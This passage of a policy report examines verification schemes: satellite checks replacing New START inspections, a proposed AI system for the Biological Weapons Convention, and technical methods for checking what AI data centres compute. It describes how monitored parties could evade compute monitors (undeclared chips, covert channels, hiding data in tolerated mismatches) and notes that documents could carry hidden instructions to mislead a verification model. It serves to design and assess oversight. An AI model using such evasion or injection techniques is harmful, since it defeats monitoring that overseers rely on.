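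Institutions also conducted 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which investigate suspected breaches, although they ran only 21% of all the mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most in adversarial cases. This is plausible because an accusation from a neutral body is harder to dismiss than one from an enemy. But there were only 13 cases, and counting treaty provisions can't show whether the arrangements negotiators chose worked.

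### Replacing visits with satellites

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Under the treaty, each side reported how many warheads its missiles carried and inspectors could check the counts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize*. Russia had suspended its participation before the treaty expired, and it opposes intrusive inspections.

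*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an interim agreement without on-site visits. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data, and help each other check the data by satellite. They would open missile silo doors as a satellite passed overhead to show whether the silos held missiles. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry codes legible from space, and AI would find, classify and count the bombers in satellite images. To show how many warheads a missile carried, its owner would uncover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way down.

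Morić and Korda admit that a satellite cannot distinguish a cone containing a warhead from a decoy, but they argue that the display would still set an upper limit on the number of warheads. This is a good answer for a treaty that caps numbers, because a decoy can only make its owner's total look higher. It would not help with a treaty that required states to destroy warheads, because a state could substitute a decoy for a real one.

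The reply also doesn't account for objects that a state declares non-nuclear. New START inspectors could use the neutron detector to confirm that such an object contained no warhead, which no satellite can do. If a state claimed that some of the cones on display were non-nuclear, the other side would have to count them all as warheads or take the state's word.

Timing is a more serious weakness, because a crew could display a missile with one warhead and add two more after the satellite had gone. Inspectors who visited also saw a missile on only one day, but they chose which one to examine at short notice. A satellite agreement would need a similar rule, with the verifier naming the missile shortly before the pass. Otherwise the host could prepare a few missiles for display and load the others as it liked.

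The AI is probably the least troublesome part of monitoring strategic bombers from images. Fishing monitors search whole oceans for unknown boats, but bombers operate from a small number of known bases, so analysts could check every image themselves. If a model mistook a painted outline for a bomber, they could easily correct it. Aircraft inside hangars are a bigger problem, which only their owner's cooperation can solve.

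Russia may be reluctant to cooperate in this way. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers parked in the open, and a rule requiring Russia to display its bombers would make such attacks easier to plan. Short displays at agreed times would reduce the danger, but the verifier would also see less.

Morić and Korda's main precedent is SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless observed its limits until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence instead of on-site inspections. Today's satellites are far better and more numerous. But SALT II limited launchers, which are large and hard to hide, so it is good evidence for the part of the proposal that covers launchers and weak evidence for counting warheads.

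New START avoided the problem for bombers by counting each as one warhead, whatever it carried. Morić and Korda suggest that a new agreement could extend such rules to missiles. If the two sides agreed to count every missile of a certain type as carrying, say, four warheads, they would only need to count missiles, which satellites do well. The total would not be the true number of warheads, and a state could load more than the rule assumed, but both governments could check the figure without on-site inspections.

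## The proposed AI verification system for biological weapons

The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors, cameras or instruments to verify compliance. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI for this purpose, but no detailed design has become public since. The idea can still be assessed by examining the records such a system would have to use and what it would have to determine.

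### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now about 190 states, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The treaty's "general purpose criterion" allows a state to hold any germ or toxin for a peaceful purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose, and prohibits everything else. Because the criterion does not rely on a list of forbidden germs, it covers undiscovered ones too, but it makes compliance depend on intent. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the American non-profit NTI, identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness.

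Nuclear inspectors can check for missing uranium by comparing the amount entering a plant with the amount leaving it. *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025), a series of reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, points out that this works badly in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. Someone could take a drop from a flask of bacteria, and the remaining bacteria would soon replace what was taken.

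The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly kept a large weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its facilities in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 100 people, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, though other counts are nearer 70. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 on-site and off-site measures that might help verify compliance. Negotiators then worked for years on a legally binding protocol. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The talks ran by consensus, so its refusal ended them, though it was not the only obstacle. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who took part, later recalled that states still disagreed on many fundamental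 issues.

The convention is left with a small support unit and an annual exchange of declarations, in which states report on such things as laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. Judging by CBW Events' figures, the whole convention runs on about $2 million a year. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

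### Two minutes in New York

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would take the lead in enforcing the convention and would build "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years. The White House released no accompanying plan.

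Russia, which has repeatedly blocked consensus in the convention's meetings, called the proposal "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, did not mention the proposal when he addressed a UN committee the next month. He called a verification mechanism the most effective means of ensuring compliance (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*), which has long been China's position.

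American officials then described something less ambitious. On 22 October the United States (2025) invited other countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools". On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, who accused China of a nuclear test the following February, spoke at a lunchtime side event in Geneva. He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures". The uses he listed were more modest:

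- improving the annual declarations and helping states to fill them in
- flagging potentially problematic research
- monitoring supply chains, detecting attacks early and tracing who was responsible
- screening orders for synthetic DNA

The United States' flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. The Trench reports that officials from three other departments hardly mentioned verification and sidestepped a question about how anyone would make sure such a system worked. The United States did not submit a working paper on the proposal at that month's negotiations.

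### The negotiations in 2026

Those negotiations take place in a Working Group set up in 2022, where the convention's members look for ways to strengthen it. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a clear consensus in February that a conference in 2027 should create a new group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to consider only the ban itself and the duty to destroy or convert existing stocks, but many other delegations wanted a wider scope.

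In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding". By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on almost all the text about what the new group might discuss, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the whole draft report, but any of this could still be undone, because nothing is final until they adopt the whole report. The tenth session, which opens on 7 December, gives them five more days. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes doubts about whether they have made enough progress to finish on time.

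CBW Events' reports on the two 2026 sessions record American interventions on donors, codes of conduct and the choice of experts, but none on the AI system. In August, Meyer, who now chairs the group, did raise AI as a danger, mentioning reports of its use to design new viruses.

Even if the December session succeeds, the new group will only study verification. Guthrie expects substantive negotiations to begin, at best, after a further conference in 2032. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Paxton and Yassif, 2025) divides the options for greater transparency into collecting and analysing data, procedures to support that work, and institutions to house it. AI could do much of the analysis, but states would still have to agree on the procedures and institutions.

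### One vaccine plant

Suppose a plant makes anthrax vaccine for cattle. The usual vaccine contains live spores of a weakened strain, so the plant has a legitimate reason to grow anthrax bacteria in large tanks, similar to those a weapons programme would need. An AI system detects that the plant has bought a second tank and that two of its scientists have stopped publishing. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives sudden changes in purchases and publications as examples of what AI could flag. But the plant may have bought the tank to fill a large order, and the scientists may have retired.

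| Record | What AI could notice | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A plant missing from this year's form | Whether the state hid it, closed it or forgot it |
| Publications | A team that suddenly stops publishing | Whether its work became secret or its funding ended |
| Trade and procurement | Purchases too large for the plant's known output | What the plant did with them |
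| Satellite images | New buildings, fences or guards | What is growing inside |
| DNA orders | A request for part of a dangerous germ's genome | Whether it is for a vaccine or a weapon |

The public cannot read most of the declarations. By early December 2025, a record 117 states had filed one that year. Georgetown Security Studies Review cites an earlier count of 113, of which 74 were restricted. The public could read the other 39, or about one for every five members of the convention. Member governments can read the restricted declarations too, so a system they ran together would have more data. However, delegates at the Working Group stressed that states had not designed the declarations for judging compliance.

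Trade records have worked best in the past. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq found that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Confronted with this, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents. AI could look for similar mismatches in many countries at once. But after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors had extraordinary powers to demand an explanation and visit the sites.

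DNA screening is better at preventing crimes than at verifying a treaty. Companies that make DNA to order compare requests with lists of dangerous germs and toxins. A newly designed sequence may not match anything on the lists, so a model that predicts what a sequence does could catch orders that the lists miss. Screening could stop a terrorist from buying dangerous DNA, but a government can make its own.

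A biological weapons program may also have no single suspicious site. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* warns that a modern weapon can be a workflow of design data, DNA synthesis, experiments and production spread across different countries. If the work is divided this way, each laboratory might look ordinary.

### Twenty thousand laboratories

Suppose that 20,000 laboratories and plants around the world could contribute to a biological weapon, and that 10 of them do. An AI system flags 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the others. That makes 8 true alarms and about 400 false ones, so only about 2% of the alarms are true.

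Analysts could then ask each government for an explanation. Suppose the answers clear 95% of the flagged innocent sites, but also half the flagged weapons sites, because their cover stories are good enough to pass. Of the 24 sites left, 4 are weapons sites. Inspectors could manage a list that short, but nobody has the right to inspect under the convention, and 6 of the 10 weapons sites are not on the list.

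False alarms would also affect some countries more than others. If errors are independent, a country with 100 such laboratories has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in each round of checks, while a country with five has a 10% chance. Georgetown Security Studies Review also predicts that a system would flag open, data-rich countries too often and watch secretive or poorer ones too little.

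All these error rates are invented, and real ones would be very hard to obtain. Developers need examples of violations to train a model and to measure how often it misses one. Only a few biological weapons programmes are well documented, and most date from before laboratories put their work online.

### Whose data, whose model

Since 2022 Russia has accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories, an accusation that Fluegel attributes to disinformation campaigns. In November 2022 only China voted with Russia for a Security Council investigation. Someone would have to decide whether to include Russia's documents in the system's data. Including them might lead the model to flag the Ukrainian laboratories based on propaganda, but Russia could call the system rigged if they were left out.

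CBW Events asks whether a shared system would learn from classified information, which might then leak. Without that material, the system would have less information than the best intelligence agencies already have. The United States could add its intelligence to a system of its own, but other countries could not check the result.

Fluegel suggests that the chance to export American AI could keep Trump interested in the convention. The same prospect could put off other governments, because some will resist a system controlled by one country or company, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. The members could instead publish a common set of records and let each government run its own model on them. Anyone could then repeat an analysis, as a shipowner can with public satellite images, but only for records that states were willing to publish.

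Withholding records would be the easiest way to cheat. A state could leave a laboratory off its declaration and ban its scientists from publishing on the secret work, while letting them keep publishing harmless papers so that a sudden gap in their publications didn't expose them. A state could also plant false purchase notices or research papers to incriminate a rival, and AI has made such material as easy to fabricate as fake war footage. A document could also contain hidden instructions meant to mislead the model.

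Hashes would not expose planted documents, but trade records offer some protection because the seller's country keeps its own copy. A state that wanted to hide an import would need help from the exporter or a false buyer in a third country.

### How an accused state could answer

Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes giving a state notice of any concern, the reasons for it and time to reply in writing. If doubts remained, the existing consultations would follow. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes a right for states to appeal against an assessment, and a scale of compliance instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

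The reasons matter most because the owner of the vaccine plant can respond to them, whereas it can't rebut a risk score of 0.83. If the stated reason is that the owner bought a tank in March and reported no increase in production, it could produce sales records for the extra doses, or invite foreign scientists to take samples and confirm that the tank held the vaccine strain.

Even that would show only what was in the tank that day. No photograph can show what a laboratory's staff intend to do, whereas the Irish farmer could settle the dispute over her field with a photograph of her beans. Guilty states may also refuse to answer. According to New Paradigms Forum, American officials have raised concerns with Russia for years, and Russia has only stonewalled. Such silence is suspicious, but an innocent state might also stay silent to protect commercial or defence secrets.

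### Transparency without a verdict

Many who favour using AI do not want it to judge compliance. *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025) argues that AI can add to declarations, consultations and on-site checks but not replace them. An article in *Georgetown Security Studies Review* proposes using AI to produce leads for human analysts.

The case for this limited role is good. About 70 members filed no declaration in 2025, and Bhutan told the Working Group that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not political will. Software that drafts and translates the forms would help such countries, and an official could correct its mistakes before filing. It could also compare forms across years and languages, which would help governments decide what to ask one another.

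Sceptics reply that none of this is verification. According to The Trench, the uses proposed in Geneva have only tenuous links to the convention, and those links concern how states carry out the treaty at home. Calling the system verification could also do harm if a state whose declaration raised no flags claimed that the system had cleared it. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, lists conceptual clarity among the problems that members must resolve before they deploy any new method. Members still disagree about which of the treaty's obligations to verify.

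Fluegel accepts that AI cannot solve the verification problem, but he makes a political argument. The United States, which ended the 2001 talks, was showing interest again, and he argues that supporters of the convention should have used that interest to win money and attention for the convention, whatever became of the AI system. He warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was already fading, and the 2026 sessions suggest he was right about the AI plan. The United States has gone along with the proposal for a new group on verification, a real change from 2001, but that proposal was already in the chair's draft before Trump spoke, so little of the credit belongs to his speech.

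Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a voluntary one-year pilot that would use only declarations and public data. Its measures of success would be more complete declarations, the number of questions raised and resolved, how many states took part, and whether they found the process fair. These are sensible measures of transparency, but they would not show whether the flags were right. A volunteer government could test that by adding the records of a mock weapons programme to its own data without telling the analysts where. The organisers could count how many of the mock sites the analysts found and how many real vaccine plants they wrongly suspected.

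## Checking what AI data centres compute

An AI data centre, like a vaccine plant, can be used for permitted or prohibited purposes. The chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a more dangerous model, and the building looks the same either way. The work is easier to check than a tank of bacteria because it is arithmetic, so someone with the inputs can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

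No treaty yet limits what states may compute. Most proposals concern training, in which a developer adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well, and inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large-scale training and dangerous AI research but leave current applications available. Cankaya's working draft from the same institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives examples of other rules that rivals might agree on: states would report AI systems during and after training, approve each one before use, and ban uses such as covert influence campaigns.

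All these rules depend on compute, the chips and processing time that AI needs. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute suits monitoring because it is measurable and concentrated in a few places, and adds that developers' self-reports do not replace outside oversight.

### Finding the chips

A verifier first has to know where the chips are. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, uses about 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with its share of the servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them draws about 140 megawatts, as much as 115,000 American homes. It needs its own substation and long rows of coolers, which satellites can photograph during construction. Records from the electricity grid can confirm the load. Neither source shows whether the site holds AI chips, because a bitcoin mine can look similar and use as much power.

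Smaller sites are harder to spot. A warehouse with 15,000 H100s would draw about 21 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area. By common estimates, those chips could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about six weeks.

Chip records can help because only a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, make most advanced AI chips. A treaty could track each chip from the factory to the data centre, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. But suppose the factories' records show a million chips and inspectors can find only 985,000. The missing 1.5% might have burned out or been miscounted, but 15,000 chips would also be enough to fill a hidden warehouse.

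Sales records also miss smuggling. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in breach of export controls. Chips that China makes for itself would not appear in foreign records, so China would have to disclose its own factories' records.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists proving a negative among the main difficulties. A state can show inspectors a data centre but has no comparable way to show that it has no others.

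### Recording the traffic

Once the verifier knows about a data centre, it needs evidence of what the chips there computed. Cankaya's design assumes that the monitored party is a government working with all its companies, and that the verifier is an equally capable rival that wants to steal the other side's models. It also assumes that neither side trusts any chip the other has made or handled.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe.

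1. The request enters a group of a few hundred chips through an optical cable, and the answer leaves through the same cable. The group has no other connection to the outside.
2. A splitter on the cable sends a copy of the light to a network tap, a device that computes a hash of each batch of data. The tap cannot run new programs, and it processes a recipe and a file transfer in the same way.
3. The hashes go to both sides and serve as the monitored party's commitments.
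4. The monitored party keeps the data and writes a manifest of what each stretch of traffic was.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The monitored party has to put the matching data into a closed computing environment inside its own data centre.
6. Computers there check the data against the hashes, run the declared model on the recorded request, and compare the result with the recorded answer.
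7. Other software, which may include AI models, checks whether the work was allowed. Only a finding in a format agreed in advance leaves the environment.

The tap is the verifier's device in a rival's building, so the monitored party needs to be sure that the tap sends out only hashes. A splitter on the outgoing cable gives the monitored party a copy of everything the tap sends, and the monitored party checks the hashes by recomputing them from its own data. Secrets could also leak through the timing of the signals or slight variations in the light. To prevent this, the monitored party converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then passes it on in batches. The monitored party could tamper with the signal during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal for the verifier to compare with the original.

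The closed environment contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. They receive the same inputs, and a result leaves only if all of them produce it. The environment is an information barrier, like those proposed for inspecting nuclear warheads, but neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

Running a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to guarantee that they have not been rigged. Cankaya's design therefore has a small, simple computer send the request to a fast AI chip but withhold the recorded answer. A rigged chip cannot return a matching answer without doing the calculation, because it has no access to the recorded one.

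If the monitored party cannot supply the data, or the data do not match the hash, the party fails the check outright. If a recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, an investigation follows, since the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. Disagreement among the computers also leads to an investigation, and no finding is released in the meantime.

The verifier can re-examine the record for as long as the monitored party keeps the data. Better software may later detect cheating that current software missed, so a cheat would have to evade future methods as well as present ones.

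### How many records to check

Recomputing everything would take about as much compute as the original work, so the verifier checks a sample. If a share *f* of the records breaks the rules and the verifier picks *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *f* is 1%, the chance that all 300 samples are clean is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%, so the verifier catches the cheating about 95% of the time.

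| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are in breach | If 0.1% are in breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detecting cheating takes about 3/*f* samples, where *f* is the fraction of records that involve cheating. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 samples give the same assurance for a million records as for 17 billion, which is Cankaya's figure for the daily requests to a fleet of 200,000 chips. On that fleet, though, cheating in 0.1% of the records means 17 million prohibited requests a day. A 95% chance of detecting this takes about 3,000 samples, which the verifier can collect in ten days by taking 300 new samples a day.

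A state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to escape detection every time. As with false subsidy claims, deterrence depends on both the chance of detection and the penalty. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography under which a 26% chance is enough to deter cheating if the penalty is about four times the expected gain.

The formula assumes that every check of a bad record exposes it. Recomputation should reliably reveal an unapproved model, but deciding whether someone has used an approved model for a banned purpose takes judgement. If 1% of the records involve a banned use and the check recognises only half of those cases, a sample of 300 records has a 78% chance of catching at least one.

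Records also cover different amounts of compute. One may cover writing a recipe and another a day's work on a training run, so a verifier concerned about training should make each record's chance of being chosen proportional to the compute it covers.

Honest records can also fail checks because of software bugs or damaged data. If 0.1% of them do, 3,000 checks will produce three failures on average, the same number as if 0.1% of the records were in breach. Cankaya warns that treating every bug as a violation would soon destroy an agreement, while a state that can blame every failure on a bug could break the agreement with little risk. The draft proposes measuring the usual faults before the system goes into service and agreeing on steps of investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice, but it does not say what those steps would be.

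### Why a repeated calculation can differ

Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

An AI chip adds thousands of numbers at a time, and the order in which it adds them can affect how the result is rounded. That order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the developer has divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips process together (the batch size). A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, according to calculated scores, so a rounding difference can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied.

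One solution is to record everything that affects the order of operations. According to Cankaya, only the batch size changes during normal inference, so the monitored party would need to log just one extra number per step. Software can then imitate the original rounding, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but the program is not yet fast enough for large-scale use.

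The verifier can instead tolerate some differences. In current prototypes, about 1% of the recomputed output does not match the original, according to a discussion under the forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*. One participant feared that a secret model could therefore produce 1% of all answers undetected. Another replied that the 1% applies to the tokens within each answer, so the verifier should judge whole answers.

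The reply is right when mismatches are counted over a whole answer. A 1,000-token answer from the approved model would contain about 10 mismatches. If an unapproved model's answer contained 300, a limit of 50 would easily separate the two. Answers from the approved model would almost never reach 50 unless their mismatches had a common cause, such as an unlogged software update. Any tolerance still leaves a little room to hide information in the traffic, and exact replay would remove that room.

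### Work that never enters the record

The *f* in the sampling formula is a share of the records, not of all the computing a state does. If a state runs its secret training on chips outside the system, *f* is zero and no number of samples will detect the training, even if the system covers 95% of the country's chips.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every way of slowing AI development fails if a company can break the rules on chips that nobody monitors. This includes rules that do not mention compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally.

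The verifier can make unrecorded work difficult inside a declared data centre. In Cankaya's design, people and sensors monitor the building, enclosures and filters block stray signals, and inspectors examine a random selection of the equipment. The aim is to keep any hidden communication below about a thousand bits a second, because stopping it completely would be much harder. The verifier can also compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done in that time. If the recorded work accounts for only 70% of the capacity of a group of chips, the monitored party has to explain the rest.

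In another check, the verifier fills a computer's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If a secret program is using some of the memory, the computer has to fetch the missing pieces from somewhere else. Reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond and fetching from another server takes one or two microseconds, so the delay should be measurable. Filling the working memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes. Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a device on the network distinguished one server's memory from another's.

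A simpler approach is to limit how fast the chips can communicate, because training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange updates, while inference mostly sends out text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing cables that carry about 400 gigabytes a second between server racks with ones that carry 100 megabytes, or using taps to verify a limit of 100 kilobytes a second.

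| Speed of the link | Time to send the weights of a trillion-weight model (2 terabytes) |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second | 5 seconds |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days |

Developers can reorganise training so that chips exchange less data, so the real slowdown would be smaller than the table suggests. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* gives a central estimate that restricted training would be 1,000 to 10,000 times less efficient than unrestricted training. At the lower figure, 100,000 restricted chips would do the work of about 100 unrestricted ones. The company is promoting this method, so its estimate needs an independent test.

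These measures can cover only sites the verifier knows about. Cameras in declared nuclear plants have the same limitation, but it is likely to be worse for AI because chips are easier to move than an enrichment plant.

### Attestation and its alternatives

Hardware attestation would require much less new equipment. A chip with this feature signs a statement identifying the software it is running, much as a C2PA camera signs a photograph, and the verifier checks the signature. Some AI chips on the market already have a version of this feature.

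The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip and everyone who helped make it. Cankaya cites researchers who showed that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change added no circuits and was nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft therefore advises against waiting for an AI chip that two rival states could trust.

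Attestation can still be useful as one safeguard among several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

If each layer independently had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one of six would detect it 98% of the time. But a secret data centre would have no monitoring devices, and the verifier would not be requesting signatures from its chips. That would leave only the three layers that rely on people, with a combined chance of 88%. These odds are invented, and an official who fears prison may be far less than 50% likely to speak up.

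Harack's report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly predicts that checks on large data centres will be feasible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme in the report combines narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can process secrets without revealing them. The shared data centre is the hardest part, for the same reasons that led Cankaya to give each side its own computers. Detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons would be harder to verify, according to the report, and states would resist these inspections most strongly.

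In November 2026, researchers from China, the United States and other countries published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They divide the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Audits and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof, and taps and sensors under infrastructure. The researchers treat the three as complementary and say that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

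| Method | What the verifier has to trust | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip's makers and suppliers | Sabotaged chips and undeclared ones |
| Taps and recomputation | Cables and splitters that both sides can inspect | Work that never crosses a tap |
| Cryptographic proofs | The mathematics and the software | Work that nobody has to prove |
| Power sensors | An honest sample of permitted work | Work on chips without sensors |
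| Audits and whistleblowers | Company files and staff who are willing to talk | Whatever the staff do not know or will not reveal |

### What engineers have tested

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. Work since then has made real progress, mostly on individual components. More than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May to discuss methods ranging from recomputation to analogue sensors.

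The most detailed recent test measured electric current. A chip draws current in different patterns during training and inference, and a sensor around the supply cable can record these patterns without accessing the data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from a GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on, while it was idle, training or doing inference. A model then learned the patterns of the permitted work (idling and inference), without any examples of prohibited training, and flagged anything that looked different.

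The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That false alarm rate would be too high for a large site. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Because large training runs use many chips at once, a verifier could ignore alarms from single chips and respond only when hundreds went off together. This would work if the false alarms were independent, but a new version of the inference software could trigger them across the whole site. The rate is also imprecise because it is based on only one alarm.

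The method depends on a sample that accurately represents permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the sample, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which made the omission obvious. Secretly including training in the sample was more dangerous, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. The verifier would need to supervise the recording of the sample closely.

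Cryptographers are working on proofs that could replace the closed environment. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The proofs show which model gave an answer, but not that the company's other chips were idle.

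Such proofs have been slow to compute. zkLLM, an earlier system that Cankaya cites, needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. Even proofs this slow could be useful, because the verifier only needs to check a sample of requests. One hundred GPUs could make about 11,000 proofs a day, and if all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests were in breach. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long, so the same assurance would need 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of a fleet of 200,000. That estimate extrapolates a trend well beyond the models on which it has been measured.

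Network taps, one part of a system for checking what AI data centres compute, are ordinary commercial products that stock exchanges and telephone companies already use. Other parts are less advanced. Engineers at Amodo, a British company, have run initial experiments in verifiably wiping memory. A device that removes hidden signals from network traffic exists as a research prototype on a programmable switch, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version fixed in hardware, and nobody has made one. The cost of the taps depends on how much traffic enters and leaves a working AI data centre, which is uncertain.

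What to build next depends on politics. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests that a verifier might want to check, for example, that a particular model has passed agreed tests or that training follows agreed code and data. Some tools can help check compliance with several rules and others with only one, so the company asks governments and AI developers which claims matter most.

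### Accounting for a company's compute

An audit could start sooner than a treaty because it relies on records that companies can keep themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies account for all their compute in four steps.

1. The company logs every job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers then decide which jobs improve AI capabilities, and the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
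3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of, for example, 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

In the proposal's example, a company devotes 66% of its compute to improving capabilities. Under a slowdown, this falls to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 21% to about half. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster and should be used to build stronger controls.

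Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure, though this is a forecast for a proposed system, not a measured error rate. If the 6% refers to all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. That would still be less than a third of the 66% in their example. So the method could be accurate enough to confirm a large reduction but not to enforce a ban on one modest training run.

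The 30 sampled projects give some protection against false labels. If the company samples in proportion to compute, a mislabelled project that used 10% of the non-capabilities compute would have a 96% chance of appearing in the report. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description.

Classifying the work is probably the weakest step. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and admit that the boundary is hard to define. Employees may also bias their labels without anyone ordering them to lie. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws the same lesson from nuclear agreements, where definitions are tedious to negotiate and critical to the result. Intent poses a similar problem for the biological weapons treaty, but an auditor of AI companies can at least examine the code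 and logs.

### The dispute over inference-only checks

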